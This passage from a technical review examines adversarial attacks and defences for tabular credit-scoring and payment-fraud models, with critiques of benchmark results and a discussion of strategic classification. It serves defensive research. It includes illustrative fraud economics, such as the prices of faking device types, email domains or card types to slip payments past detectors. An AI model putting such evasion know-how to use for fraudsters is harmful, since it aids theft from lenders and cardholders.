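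The same problem can make a model look better than it is. Since the robust score covers only defaulters, a model that rejects every applicant would get 100 per cent. One version of TabNet, which Simonetto and colleagues trained adversarially with added synthetic loans, did reject almost everyone. They leave such collapsed models out of their main comparisons, but smaller shifts in the same direction are harder to notice. TabTransformer's clean score rose by about four points with adversarial training, so both its clean and robust accuracy appear to improve. Its accuracy on all loans, however, fell from 63.3 to 59.0 per cent. These figures imply that the share of good borrowers it approved fell from about 62 to 55 per cent. A lender would therefore have to decide how many more creditworthy applicants it is willing to turn away in exchange for robustness.

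These results are from 2024, and the benchmark's live leaderboard accepts new models and defences, so the table is not a reliable ranking of current methods. The benchmark also does not report the robustness of XGBoost, a common alternative to neural networks that combines many decision trees. XGBoost had the highest ROC AUC on the loan data at 0.723, just ahead of TabNet.

### A distance limit on top of the constraints

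TabularBench requires an altered application to satisfy the constraints and also stay inside a norm ball, within an L2 distance of 0.5 from the original. The benchmark therefore does not test larger lies that a lender would fail to notice.

With one-hot encoding, changing a loan's purpose turns one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, an L2 distance of √2, or about 1.41. If the benchmark counts these columns the same way as the others, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can't lie about the loan's purpose, although this is among the easiest lies to tell. The benchmark's software supports other distances, so a lender could choose a limit that better reflects which lies its staff would notice.

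The choice of limit can change the outcome. When the researchers raised it from 0.5 to 5 on a dataset of phishing web addresses, the robust accuracy of a TabNet model with adversarial training alone fell to zero, while that of a version also trained on synthetic data stayed above 40 per cent.

The distance limit may also explain the benchmark's odd results on malicious software. This dataset contains 17,584 Windows programs, some harmless and some malicious, with 24,222 features and seven constraints. Every network resisted CAA almost completely, with robust accuracy between 93 and 97 per cent after ordinary training and between 92 and 99 per cent after adversarial training. Simonetto and colleagues say the programs are hard to attack because they have so many features and most of these are involved in every constraint. But many of the features record which outside functions a program imports.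 If the data stores each import as 0 or 1, adding one import is a change of 1, which is twice the distance limit. Near-perfect scores under this test are therefore weak evidence that the models would resist someone who can rewrite a program.

Even with these limits, the benchmark helps show whether a common metric can stand in for a domain-specific one. Simonetto and colleagues tested each model with attacks that ignored the constraints and with attacks that respected them. For models with ordinary training, robustness to the first kind of attack did not predict robustness to the second. For models that combined adversarial training with synthetic data, the two rose together in three of the five designs (TabTransformer, STG and VIME). Attacks that ignored the constraints also made models look more robust than they were, even though such attacks have more options. This is probably because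 they produced invalid files, which the benchmark counts as failed attacks. A developer who tested only with a standard attack could therefore choose the wrong network and overestimate how safe it was.

### The Lending Club study of 2026

Niewzwaag and colleagues kept the norm ball but restricted which fields an attack could change. Their attacks could alter the applicant's annual income, debt-to-income ratio, balance on credit cards and similar accounts, share of available credit in use, purpose of the loan, and postal code. This prevents an attack from producing an applicant with 17 open accounts out of a total of 3. An altered file can still be invalid, because the attack changes income and the debt-to-income ratio separately, although the ratio depends on income. A lender would also normally get card balances from a credit bureau, so an applicant could not invent them. Niewzwaag and colleagues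 acknowledge that their attacks are stylised and do not fully reflect what is feasible or the checks that lenders carry out.

The three kinds of model were logistic regression (a linear model), an ordinary neural network, and a transformer, which weighs the fields against one another. Each adversarially trained version learned from 80 per cent clean files and 20 per cent altered ones. Three of the attacks, FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, were gradient attacks. The fourth, salt-and-pepper noise, pushes randomly chosen values to their minimum or maximum and swaps categories at random, so it resembles data-entry errors more than an applicant's attempt to get a loan.

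The ROC AUC of the transformer with FGSM training rose from 0.901 on clean files to 0.980 when applicants attacked it with FGSM. The table compares this model with the undefended transformer.

| Training | Test files | ROC AUC | Defaulters rejected (%) | Good borrowers approved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 0.905 | 75.9 | 84.0 |
| Ordinary | FGSM | 0.868 | 65.6 | 84.0 |
| Ordinary | DeepFool | 0.856 | 50.5 | 84.0 |
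| Ordinary | Salt-and-pepper | 0.864 | 73.9 | 80.8 |
| FGSM | Clean | 0.901 | 68.4 | 88.6 |
| FGSM | FGSM | 0.980 | 94.4 | 88.6 |
| FGSM | DeepFool | 0.894 | 64.6 | 88.6 |
| FGSM | Salt-and-pepper | 0.858 | 66.4 | 85.3 |

A worst-case attack cannot make a model more accurate, because every norm ball includes the original application, and an attacker who finds no useful change can submit it unaltered. Yet the FGSM-trained transformer rejected 94.4 per cent of defaulters who altered their applications and only 68.4 per cent of those who did not. Of the roughly 12,300 defaulters in each test set, about 3,900 would have got a loan with a truthful application, compared with about 700 with an altered one. Defaulters did better by applying truthfully, so the attack was not worst-case.

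The gradient attacks, FGSM and DeepFool, seem to have altered only the files of people who defaulted. The share of good borrowers approved (last column) is the same under both attacks as for clean files and changes only under salt-and-pepper noise, and the other models show the same pattern. If the gradient attacks had also altered good borrowers' files, at least a few decisions would almost certainly have changed. The study also describes versions of the attacks that push defaulters towards the "fully paid" class.

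That gives the model a shortcut. In training, every file altered by FGSM belonged to a defaulter, and FGSM moves each field it changes by the same fixed amount, so the alteration itself became a sign of default. Niewzwaag and colleagues write that the model "learns to recognise" the shift, which makes altered defaulters easier to pick out, but they still count the result as a large gain in robustness.

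It would be a real gain if applicants had to keep using the alteration that the model was trained on. The logistic regression results suggest that the test assumed this. A linear model's score is a weighted sum, so an attack that follows the model's own gradient towards "fully paid" cannot lower an applicant's score, and therefore cannot cause the model to reject more defaulters. But the logistic regression with FGSM training rejected 71.0 per cent of defaulters on clean files and 86.8 per cent under FGSM. Either the attack contained an error, or the researchers made the altered files with a different model, most likely the undefended one. They do not state which model they used.

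If the test attacks were generated against the undefended model, the defence may have a simple weakness. Suppose the undefended model treats a high income as a sign of repayment, so the attack inflates incomes. Adversarial training fits the new model to many defaulters with inflated incomes, and it may learn to treat a high income as a sign of default. An applicant attacking the new model would have to understate their income. Testing against the old attack cannot reveal this, which is why researchers who work on images insist on adaptive attacks.

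Under a proper worst-case test, the FGSM-trained transformer's ROC AUC could be at most 0.901, its score on clean files. The undefended model scores 0.868 under FGSM, so adversarial training may have raised ROC AUC by up to 0.033, rather than the 0.112 calculated from the published figures. The actual improvement could also be zero or negative. Measuring it would require attacking each trained model directly and letting every applicant keep the original file when that works better.

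The claim that adversarial training does not harm performance on clean files also needs qualifying. With FGSM training, the transformer's clean accuracy rose from 82.4 to 84.6 per cent, but the share of defaulters it rejected fell by 7.5 percentage points. Accuracy rose because the model approved more good borrowers, who are about four times as common as defaulters. Niewzwaag and colleagues note that missing a defaulter usually costs more than refusing a good borrower. The transformer's ROC AUC is almost the same with and without FGSM training, so a different cut-off could probably undo most of this change.

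### What carried over between attacks

FGSM and PGD produced almost the same files in the study by Niewzwaag and colleagues, so the good transfer between the two attacks means less than it seems to. With a budget of 0.1, PGD's 40 steps of 0.01 end where FGSM's single step does, unless the gradient changes sign along the way. For the undefended transformer, the two attacks gave results that match to every digit in the table, including the number of applicants rejected.

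DeepFool is a better test of transfer because it makes the smallest change that works instead of using a whole budget. Niewzwaag and colleagues describe the benefit of training against it as "genuine boundary hardening". However, the logistic regression trained this way rejected 76.5 per cent of defaulters on clean files and 76.8 per cent under DeepFool. The increase is tiny, but it should not happen if the attack targets the model being tested, so these results probably have the same flaw.

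The evidence on salt-and-pepper noise is easier to interpret because the noise does not depend on any model. Training against gradient attacks did not help against this noise. The transformer's ROC AUC was 0.864 with no defence, 0.858 after FGSM training and 0.861 after PGD training. Training on the noise itself raised it to 0.879, and training on a mixture of all four attacks raised it to 0.875. The study's warning that a defence against one attack can give false confidence is therefore well supported, although the largest gains it reports are not well supported.

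The Lending Club data in this study may have contained information that gives away the outcome, which Simonetto and colleagues warn is true of many prepared versions of the data. The study's models had a ROC AUC of about 0.90 on clean Lending Club files, while those in TabularBench had about 0.72 on loans from the same company. The two studies prepared their data differently, so the gap does not prove that the outcome leaked. But when Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated their experiment with loans from Prosper, another US lender, the clean ROC AUC was between 0.70 and 0.71, close to the TabularBench figure.

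Even an undefended model will look robust if a field that the attacks don't change reveals the outcome. The results fit this explanation. Under DeepFool, the undefended neural network's ROC AUC fell only from 0.901 to 0.878 on Lending Club, but from 0.698 to 0.545 on Prosper, which is not far above guessing. The suspicious improvement under attack also appeared on Prosper, where the neural network with PGD training scored 0.703 on clean files and 0.822 under PGD. The replication confirms that the pattern is repeatable, but it used the same method to make the test files.

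## Payment fraud and home loans measured by the attacker's costs and gains

Feasibility rules and distance limits both leave out what a change costs the person who makes it and what that person earns if it works. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso measure both in dollars. Their example is a fraud detector that looks at the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. The detector flags a fraudster's $200 payment from an Android phone, and the fraudster alters the payment until it passes. It is hard to say whether changing $200 to $201, or Android to iPhone, is perceptible. Perceptibility may not matter either, because a fraudster who gets $2,000 past the detector has profited greatly from a very visible change. But the fraudster does have to pay to fake a different device.

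In the early years of the field, researchers measured attacks by their cost. Most switched to norms after the discovery of adversarial examples in image networks in 2013.

### A fixed budget and a required profit

Let c(x, x′) be the attacker's cost of turning the record x into x′. This is the sum of the costs of changing each field, and raising a number may cost more than lowering it. A *cost-bounded* attacker has the same budget ε for every record and can submit any feasible x′ with c(x, x′) ≤ ε.

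A *utility-bounded* attacker cares about profit. Let g(x) be the gain from a successful attack. The utility is the gain minus the cost, and the attacker goes ahead only if it is at least τ, the required profit. If altering the record does not change the gain, this condition becomes

c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ

so the budget for each record is its gain minus the required profit.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso apply this measure of costs and gains to IEEE-CIS, a public collection of about 590,000 online payments. They count the payment amount as the fraudster's gain and let the fraudster change three fields. Faking the device type costs $0.10, using another email domain costs $0.20, and getting a different type of payment card costs about $20 on darknet markets. All three together cost $20.30. The table shows what different attackers can afford.

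| Attacker | $200 payment | $2,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-bounded, ε = $10 | $10: device and email | $10: device and email |
| Utility-bounded, τ = $190 | $10: device and email | $1,810: all three |
| Utility-bounded, τ = $500 | No attack | $1,500: all three |

The cost-bounded attacker won't buy a $20 card to steal $2,000, which is a strange way to run a fraud. The utility-bounded attacker will.

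With these prices, though, budgets of $1, $3 and $10 all cover the same changes, to the device and the email domain but not the card, while $30 covers everything. A utility-bounded attacker can afford every change to a payment worth at least $20.30 more than τ, and none to a payment worth less than τ. This fits the measured success rates, which, averaged over three undefended models, were 56.6 per cent with a budget of $30 and 56.2 per cent when the attacker only had to break even.

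### Turning prices into a weighted L1 ball

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso find attacks on a finished model by searching through real records. At each step, their program makes the single change that moves the model's score furthest towards "legitimate" per dollar spent. On TabNet, the attacks it found cost 3 per cent more on average than the cheapest possible ones. But one search can take seconds and thousands of queries to the model, so it is too slow for adversarial training.

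For training, they therefore replace the true cost with one that PGD can handle:

cost = Σ mᵢ · ½‖x̄ᵢ − x̄′ᵢ‖₁ + Σ pⱼ · |xⱼ − x′ⱼ|

The first sum covers the categorical fields, where x̄ᵢ is the one-hot encoding of field i and mᵢ is the price of its cheapest change. Switching from Android to iPhone changes two columns by 1 each, so the L1 distance is 2. Half of that is 1, so the switch costs the full $0.10. The second sum covers the numerical fields, where pⱼ is the price per unit, which can differ between increases and decreases. All inputs with a cost of at most ε form a weighted L1 ball, which is asymmetric if increases and decreases have different prices.

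PGD then runs much as it does on images. When the total cost exceeds the budget, the projection shrinks each change by an amount proportional to its price and sets any change smaller than that amount to zero, so expensive changes tend to be removed first. For a utility-bounded attacker, the only difference is that each record has its own ball, of radius g(x) − τ, or zero if the gain is below τ.

Some nonlinear prices become linear after a change of scale. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso assume that an applicant can pay $10,000 to share the credit of someone with a perfect record, and that this halves the gap between the applicant's credit score and the maximum of 1. Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.75 then costs $10,000, and raising it to 0.875 costs another $10,000. If the program stores log₂(1 − score) instead of the score, these three values become −1, −2 and −3, and each step of 1 costs $10,000.

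The relaxed cost is never higher than the true cost, so the ball contains every real attack within the budget, but it also contains many impossible ones. A budget of $10 covers half of a $20 card change, which produces a payment made half by debit card and half by credit card. It also covers a hundred device changes, so PGD may put 100 in the iPhone column, where only 0 and 1 are valid. The researchers trained models with budgets of $1, $3 and $10, which all allowed the same real attacks and differed only in the impossible inputs they allowed.

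Using the lowest cost for every change to a field also loses information. Anyone can get a new Gmail address, but some other email domains no longer accept new users. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) gave each change its own cost, which is infinite if the change is impossible. They also required the columns of each categorical field to be non-negative and sum to 1, which rules out a value of 100 in a column but still allows 0.5. They report that the earlier relaxation performed significantly worse. Their method also works for decision trees, which have no gradients for PGD to follow. They train the first layer of a neural network to be robust and feed its output to the trees.

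### The option of dropping every alterable field

The second main dataset, HomeCredit, contains about 300,000 applications for home loans. The models used 33 fields, and the attacker could alter 28 of them. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso attacked logistic regression, boosted decision tree and TabNet models on each dataset. These models are now several years old.

A simple defence for a bank is to blank out every field that an attacker could change, so that no attack within the threat model can succeed. Adversarial training is worthwhile only if it produces a more accurate model than this defence does and a more robust one than ordinary training does. The table shows the accuracy of the two alternatives.

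| | IEEE-CIS | HomeCredit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, all fields | 0.755 | 0.680 |
| Alterable fields blanked out | 0.685 | 0.556 |
| Guessing | 0.500 | 0.501 |

Blanking out the fields lowered accuracy by 7 points on payments and by more than 12 on home loans, where the model was then not much better than random guessing. On a third dataset, of Twitter accounts run by people or bots, accuracy fell only from 0.775 to 0.773, so the researchers didn't test their defence there. A lender or payment company could run this comparison before spending anything on adversarial training.

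Only 3.5 per cent of IEEE-CIS payments are fraudulent, so a model that approved everything would be right 96.5 per cent of the time. The reported accuracy is 0.500 for guessing and 0.755 for the trained model, so the researchers presumably gave the two classes equal weight. If the model gets 75.5 per cent of each class right, then in 1,000 payments with the usual share of fraud it catches about 26 of 35 frauds and wrongly flags about 236 of the other 965. A card company could not rely on that detector alone. The experiments are better evidence of how the defences compare than of the losses a bank would suffer.

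### Profits before and after training

Undefended models were easy to exploit. On IEEE-CIS, a successful cost-bounded attack earned between about $10 and $125 on average, depending on the model. TabNet was at the top of that range, and attacks could succeed on close to 100 per cent of its test examples. The attack success rate for logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower, but its accuracy was only 62 per cent without any attack. On HomeCredit, the average profit per successful attack was between $400,000 and $600,000.

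The effect of adversarial training depended on whether the defender had assumed the right kind of attacker.

| Training assumed | Actual attacker | IEEE-CIS | HomeCredit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | Fixed budget | Substantial profit only for attackers who outspend the assumed budget | Same |
| Fixed budget | Required profit | More robust, but too inaccurate at $30 | Little improvement, and sometimes a higher profit for the attacker |
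| Required profit | Required profit | Success only for attackers who accept less profit than assumed | Lower success and profit, though some large frauds still worked |
| Required profit | Fixed budget | More robust | More robust, even with a high assumed profit |

The failure at $30 on IEEE-CIS occurs because that budget covers all three changes, so the output of a model that resists every affordable attack cannot depend on those fields. At best, such a model matches the one with the fields blanked out, which takes much less compute to train.

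Cost-bounded training did worst on HomeCredit, where a model trained with a $4,000 budget let utility-bounded attackers profit more than an undefended model did. The budgets were probably far too small for the large loans. An attacker who wants a $300,000 profit from a $500,000 loan can spend $200,000, but the largest training budget listed is $10,000.

The rise may also exaggerate the damage, because the researchers average the profit over successful attacks only. If eight attacks on $300,000 loans and two on $900,000 loans succeed at negligible cost, the average profit is $420,000. If a defence then stops six of the smaller frauds, the average rises to $600,000, even though the total, which a lender would want to know, falls from $4.2 million to $2.4 million. Still, the researchers saw little improvement in any kind of robustness from cost-bounded training against these attackers, so the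 averaging is unlikely to explain all of the rise.

Utility-bounded training helped against both kinds of attacker on both datasets. At equal accuracy, it consistently left profit-seeking attackers with less profit than cost-bounded training did. Against attackers with a fixed budget, cost-bounded training did better when the budget was small, and utility-bounded training did better when it was large. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso therefore recommend utility-bounded training to a defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants.

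On HomeCredit, training with a required profit of $1 million cut the attackers' success rate by 40 per cent without affecting accuracy. This is surprising because that setting gives PGD no budget on any loan below $1 million. A model trained to resist heavy manipulation of the largest applications probably learns to rely less on alterable fields in general.

### Who sets the prices

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso say the main limitation of their method is that the bank has to guess what fraudsters pay for a card. They point out that the bank needs only a lower bound on the price, because a model that withstands every attack costing up to $10 at the assumed prices also withstands an attacker who has $10 to spend and faces higher prices. Setting prices too low therefore reduces accuracy but doesn't make the model more vulnerable to fraud.

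Overestimating the attacker's costs can leave a model open to attacks it wasn't trained to stop. If the price of a card fell from $20 to $9, for example, a fraudster with $10 could change all three fields, which a model trained on the old prices wasn't meant to prevent. Underestimating the attacker's budget has the same effect. On HomeCredit, attackers with $1,000 made high profits against models trained for a budget of $10.

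Small errors in the assumed costs can matter more in strategic classification, where honest applicants also adjust their files to suit the model. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) proves that, in the worst case, a classifier that would be perfect under the assumed costs does no better than guessing if those costs are even slightly wrong. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) proposes training against the worst cost function in a plausible set. For a bank worried only about fraud, the worst case is that every cost to the attacker is as low as is plausible, so the bank would again use the lower bound.

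By that standard the HomeCredit price list is weak. Changing the email address or the hour of the application costs $0.10, a phone number $10, temporarily putting a car or a house in someone else's name $100, and a fake diploma or a different family status $1,000. Each extra dollar of claimed income costs a dollar, so an applicant who overstates their salary by $20,000 would pay $20,000, when a forged payslip should cost no more than a forged diploma. Overstating income is one of the most obvious lies on a loan form, and its listed price is far too high to be a lower bound. The researchers present these figures as hypothetical and included income partly to show that their method can handle numerical fields.

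However, the prices hardly matter next to the assumed gain. Changing all 25 alterable fields other than income and outside credit scores costs $4,340.50, less than 1 per cent of a $500,000 loan. Even if every price were ten times as high, the attacker would still make more than $450,000. The researchers count the whole loan as the attacker's gain, so the profits on HomeCredit mostly reflect loan size. This assumption suits a criminal who disappears with the money, but it fits badly if the loan pays for a house that the lender can repossess, or if the borrower repays part of it. If the gain were 5 per cent of the loan, or $25,000, a single $10,000 improvement in a credit score would use up much of the profit.

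The payment experiments rest on a weak assumption, that the fraudster cannot change the gain. The main experiments hold the amount fixed, so they exclude the jump from $200 to $2,000 in the opening example. In a further test, the researchers let fraudsters raise the amount but charged them a dollar for each extra dollar, which removes any reason to raise it. This charge is unrealistic, because a fraudster with a stolen card is spending someone else's money. Utility-bounded training still beat no defence, but even in this mild test, training against less demanding fraudsters no longer gave reliably better protection.

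### Fraudsters who pay for failed attempts

The attacker in these experiments can query the model freely and pays only for the version that works. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) dispute these assumptions for card fraud, where every query is a real transaction and a refusal can get the card blocked. They agree that imperceptibility is irrelevant, since investigators see only the few transactions that the system ranks as most suspicious. But in their threat model, the fraudster has a limited number of cards, doesn't start from an existing payment, and can't see the fields that the bank computes from the history of the card and the payment terminal.

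Failed attempts could cut a fraudster's profit considerably. If a stolen card costs $20 and the detector blocks four out of five attempts, each success takes five cards on average, or $100, so a $200 fraud nets only $100. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso's framework can account for this by subtracting the expected loss due to detection from the attacker's gain, but their experiments don't include it. Lunghi and colleagues' attack uses reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error, to get as many frauds accepted as possible in a limited number of attempts. It counts a $10 fraud and a $2,000 fraud as equal successes, so neither study models a fraudster who both pays for failures and prefers larger thefts.

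### Doing without exact prices

In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) accept that attackers want to save money but object that someone has to price every field by hand for each new application. Their program instead estimates the attacker's effort from the data. It limits each numerical change to a small fraction of that field's range, then tries to alter as few fields as possible. This is convenient, but it counts faking a device and buying a card as one altered field each, although the card costs 200 times as much.

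In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) also assign a cost to each change an attacker can make, but base it on time. A change that takes up to a day costs one unit, and one that takes several weeks costs four. They trained four kinds of model to recognise phishing websites and computed the lowest-cost set of changes that would get each site past the model. The models' accuracy ranged from 92.7 to 96.5 per cent, but the median cost of fooling each model was two units. Roughly 80 per cent or more of the changes involved the same few low-cost features.

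They also tested the effect of wrong prices. Doubling the price of the cheap features doubled the median cost to four units but left the same three features at the top. Random errors of up to 20 per cent in every price left the median at two units. A rough price list can therefore identify a model's weak points, even if it can't give a reliable dollar value for the model's robustness.

Removing some of the features an attacker could alter helped little if one that was cheap to change remained. In a set of eight features that were mostly hard to fake, nearly all the cheapest attacks began with the website's security certificate, and the median cost was still two units. Allagan and colleagues conclude that no choice of model can raise the median above this kind of limit. This conclusion is too strong, because their proof assumes that many sites can already fool the model with one cheap change.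 That assumption would not hold for a model that learned to ignore the certificate, and they did not test adversarial training, which might produce such a model.

*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) recommends building detectors around patterns that are costly for fraudsters to avoid. Organised groups tend to collect their money through a few accounts, and spreading it over many would cut into their returns. This approach works less well against occasional fraud by individuals, who leave no such pattern.

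In 2023, Kireev and colleagues built what they describe as the first robustness benchmark for tabular data in which money limits the attacker. Three years later, Zeng and colleagues still used an L∞ budget when they tested models on about 11,800 IEEE-CIS payments. When the attack had to produce valid categories, it reversed an average of 93.7 decisions with valid records. When they also froze the fields that a fraudster cannot control, the average fell to 4.3. But the budget of 0.1 was too small to switch any category, so the attack could not have changed the device, the email domain or the card type. The earlier experiments changed only those three fields, and two of the changes together cost 30 cents. The low average therefore doesn't show an improvement on TabNet's near-total failure. Zeng and colleagues describe their budget as a first stress test and call for budgets based on money and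 profit.

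## Credit applicants who game the score and applicants who improve

The fraudsters and dishonest borrowers in the previous experiments altered their files without becoming more likely to pay. Applicants can also become more likely to pay, for example after a pay rise. Adversarial training assumes that the label stays fixed, so the label may then be wrong.

Choosing the allowed set S more carefully cannot always solve this. Someone who earns $40,000 can report $60,000 or find a job that pays $60,000, and either way the change to the file is the same δ. Any S that includes the lie therefore includes the new job, and a model trained not to change its score for the lie won't change it for the job either. The same problem arises with debt, because an applicant can lower a card balance by $5,000 by paying off that amount or by moving it to a relative's card until the loan is approved.

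Checking payslips would catch the false income, but some tactics involve no lying. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) note in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that even creditworthy Americans routinely open credit lines just to raise their credit scores.

### Lending as a game

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, call this behaviour *gaming* because it breaks no rules but gives people an advantage the decision-maker did not intend. In their example, a school learns that children from homes with many books do well, and parents respond by buying an attic full of books that nobody reads. They model the situation as a game with two moves, described here with a lender in place of the school.

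1. The lender publishes a rule f, which gives +1 for approval and −1 for rejection.
2. Each applicant, knowing the rule, changes their file from x to whichever x′ maximises f(x′) − c(x, x′), where c is the cost of the change.

Moving from −1 to +1 is worth 2 to an applicant, so rejected applicants change their files only if they can reach approval at a cost below 2. Applicants who already qualify under the rule change nothing. The lender wants its decisions on the altered files to match the correct decisions for the original ones, so it has to anticipate these changes when it chooses a rule. Like a utility-bounded fraudster, each applicant weighs gain against cost, but the applicants who change their files include people who would repay.

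The difficulty of finding a good rule depends on the cost function c. If c has the form max(0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)), Hardt and colleagues have an efficient method that comes arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy. The book example fits this form, since going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. For general cost functions, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so a fast method for all cases is unlikely to exist. Hardt and colleagues also tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the assumed costs were significantly wrong.

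Hardt and colleagues point out that keeping the rule secret is unreliable, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) adds that a lender can err if it hides its rule but trains as though applicants knew it.

### Raising the cutoff from 50 to 60

Suppose that a lender gives each applicant a score from 0 to 99, and that only people whose original score is 50 or more will repay. The cutoff is 50, a loan is worth 10 to any applicant, and each extra point costs 1. Someone at 43 pays 7 to reach the cutoff and gains 3 overall. Someone at 40 would break even, and this example follows Milli and colleagues in assuming that such people raise their scores, though in the game of Hardt and colleagues they do not. Everyone with an original score of 40 or more therefore gets a loan, including those from 40 to 49, who will not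 repay.

If the lender raises the cutoff to 60, only applicants who started at 50 or above will find it worthwhile to raise their score that far, so the right people get loans again. But an applicant at 52, whom the lender would have approved at that score, now has to spend 8 to get a loan worth 10. The table assumes one applicant at each whole-number score.

| Cutoff | Bad loans | Spent by people who won't repay | Spent by people who will repay |
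|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 55 | 0 |
| 55 | 5 | 40 | 15 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 55 |

Total spending on gaming is 55 in every row. With a higher cutoff, applicants the lender wants to reject spend less and applicants it wants to approve spend more.

A worst-case attacker who can move each applicant's score by up to 10 points pushes bad borrowers up and good borrowers down. At a cutoff of 50, that produces ten bad loans and ten wrongful rejections, of people who started at 50 to 59. At 60 there are no bad loans but twenty wrongful rejections, of people who started at 50 to 69. Every cutoff between 50 and 60 leads to twenty mistakes, so a lender maximizing robust accuracy has no reason to raise the cutoff from 50 to 60. Yet a cutoff of 60 produces no mistakes with self-interested applicants, because none of them would try to get their own application rejected. Hardt and colleagues object to zero-sum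 models, where one side's gain is the other's loss, on similar grounds, because both sides benefit when a good college admits a good student.

### Who pays for a stricter rule

Milli and colleagues define the *social burden* of a rule as the average cost of getting approved for people who deserve approval. For the example's 50 good borrowers, it rises from 0 at a cutoff of 50 to 1.1 at a cutoff of 60. They assume that a change costs more the further it moves someone towards the profile of a likely repayer. Under this assumption, they prove that any rule more accurate than the naive cutoff, the one that would be best if nobody responded, also has a higher social burden. They recommend considering cutoffs between the naive one and the most accurate one, such as 55 here.

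The burden can also differ between groups. Suppose each point costs members of one group 2 because they have less money or less information. They can afford to gain only five points, so a cutoff of 60 shuts out their good borrowers who score 50 to 54. If two groups of good borrowers have the same scores but each point costs one group κ times as much as the other, the gap between their burdens is κ − 1 times the better-off group's burden, so the gap widens as the cutoff rises.

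Milli and colleagues illustrated this with 301,536 real credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, where 58 is a typical cutoff for loans at the best rates. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so raising the cutoff widened the gap in burden between the two groups at every cost per point they tried. The costs are assumptions and the data do not show anyone gaming, so the burden is calculated rather than measured. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) finds on credit-score data that separate cutoffs for each group can narrow the gap. US law forbids lenders to take race into account, which limits the practical use of that result.

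### Telling improvement from gaming

The example so far assumes that gaining points doesn't change a borrower's ability to repay. Suppose instead that people gain points by paying off debt, and that anyone who reaches 50 becomes able to repay. The original cutoff of 50 then produces only good loans, because applicants who start between 40 and 49 improve enough to repay. Raising the cutoff to 60 puts approval out of their reach, so they don't try to improve, and the lender loses ten good customers. The right cutoff depends on whether gaining points makes applicants better able to repay, which the lender can't tell from the scores alone.

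Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, make the distinction exact. For a rule f, they define improvement as

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

where Y is the outcome that the decision-maker cares about, such as repayment. If I(f) is positive, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. Their example is an employer who favours programmers with many contributions to open-source software. If contributing makes people more skilled, the rule produces better programmers. If skilled people simply contribute more, it produces only more contributions. Either explanation can account for the correlation in the employer's records.

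Miller and colleagues then prove that finding a rule that encourages improvement requires causal knowledge. A program that always finds such a rule if one exists, and otherwise reports failure, could determine which of two linked variables, A and B, causes the other. The program would be told that B is the outcome and that people can change A without effort but cannot feasibly change anything else. If A causes B, some change in A improves B, so the program finds a rule. If B causes A, changing A does nothing to B, so the program reports failure. Repeating this test for every linked pair gives the whole causal structure. Past records alone cannot generally settle that structure, so the program must have used something more, such as an experiment or an assumption. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect on average, which holds in many standard models but not all.

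A scoring rule can encourage applicants to improve even if it uses only a field that doesn't cause repayment. Miller and colleagues give an example in which X causes the outcome Y, Y causes Z, and the rule uses only Z. One version of their cost function assigns 2 to raising Z by 2 alone, but only 1 to raising Z by 2 and X by 1 together. People therefore raise both, and the rise in X improves Y. Whether a rule encourages gaming thus depends on the cost function as well as on the causes of repayment.

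*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes methods for learning causes by changing the published rule and observing how people respond, or by using past changes to the rule. These methods predict a number rather than a yes-or-no decision, and a lender who tried them would have to wait months or years to see who repaid.

### Making honest effort the best strategy

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when a decision-maker who sees only the results of effort can set a rule that makes honest effort the best strategy. Suppose a student can raise a test mark by 3 points with an hour of cheating, raise a homework mark by 3 with an hour of copying, or raise both marks by 2 with an hour of study. If the teacher counts both marks equally, an hour of study adds 2 points to the final grade, while cheating or copying adds 1.5.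 But if the test counts for 80 per cent of the grade, cheating adds 2.4 points and becomes the better choice.

Sometimes no weighting works. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the student could replace an hour of study with 24 minutes of each, get the same marks and have 12 minutes left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if such a substitution is possible, no rule under which better marks never hurt the student can make studying the best strategy. Otherwise, a weighted sum of the marks is enough.

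A lender could try the same approach by combining fields that all improve when an applicant pays off debt, such as the balance, the share of credit in use and the record of late payments. This requires that each trick improve only one of those fields, and that the lender know how each action affects each field, which is itself causal knowledge. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to pass-or-fail decisions and to people who don't fully understand the rule, which are both closer to lending. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), which studies incentives to improve over time, warns that such systems may disadvantage groups for whom effort is harder.

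Kleinberg and Raghavan also reject rules that people cannot affect at all, because such rules remove the reason to improve along with the opportunity to game the score. Removing every field that applicants can change, the simplest defence against fraud, has this drawback.

### From rejection to approval under a robust model

*Algorithmic recourse* is advice to rejected applicants about what to change to get approved. Programs that generate it usually search for the smallest change that works, as many attacks do. If a model rejects every file within a distance ε of an applicant's own, advice must change the file by more than ε to succeed.

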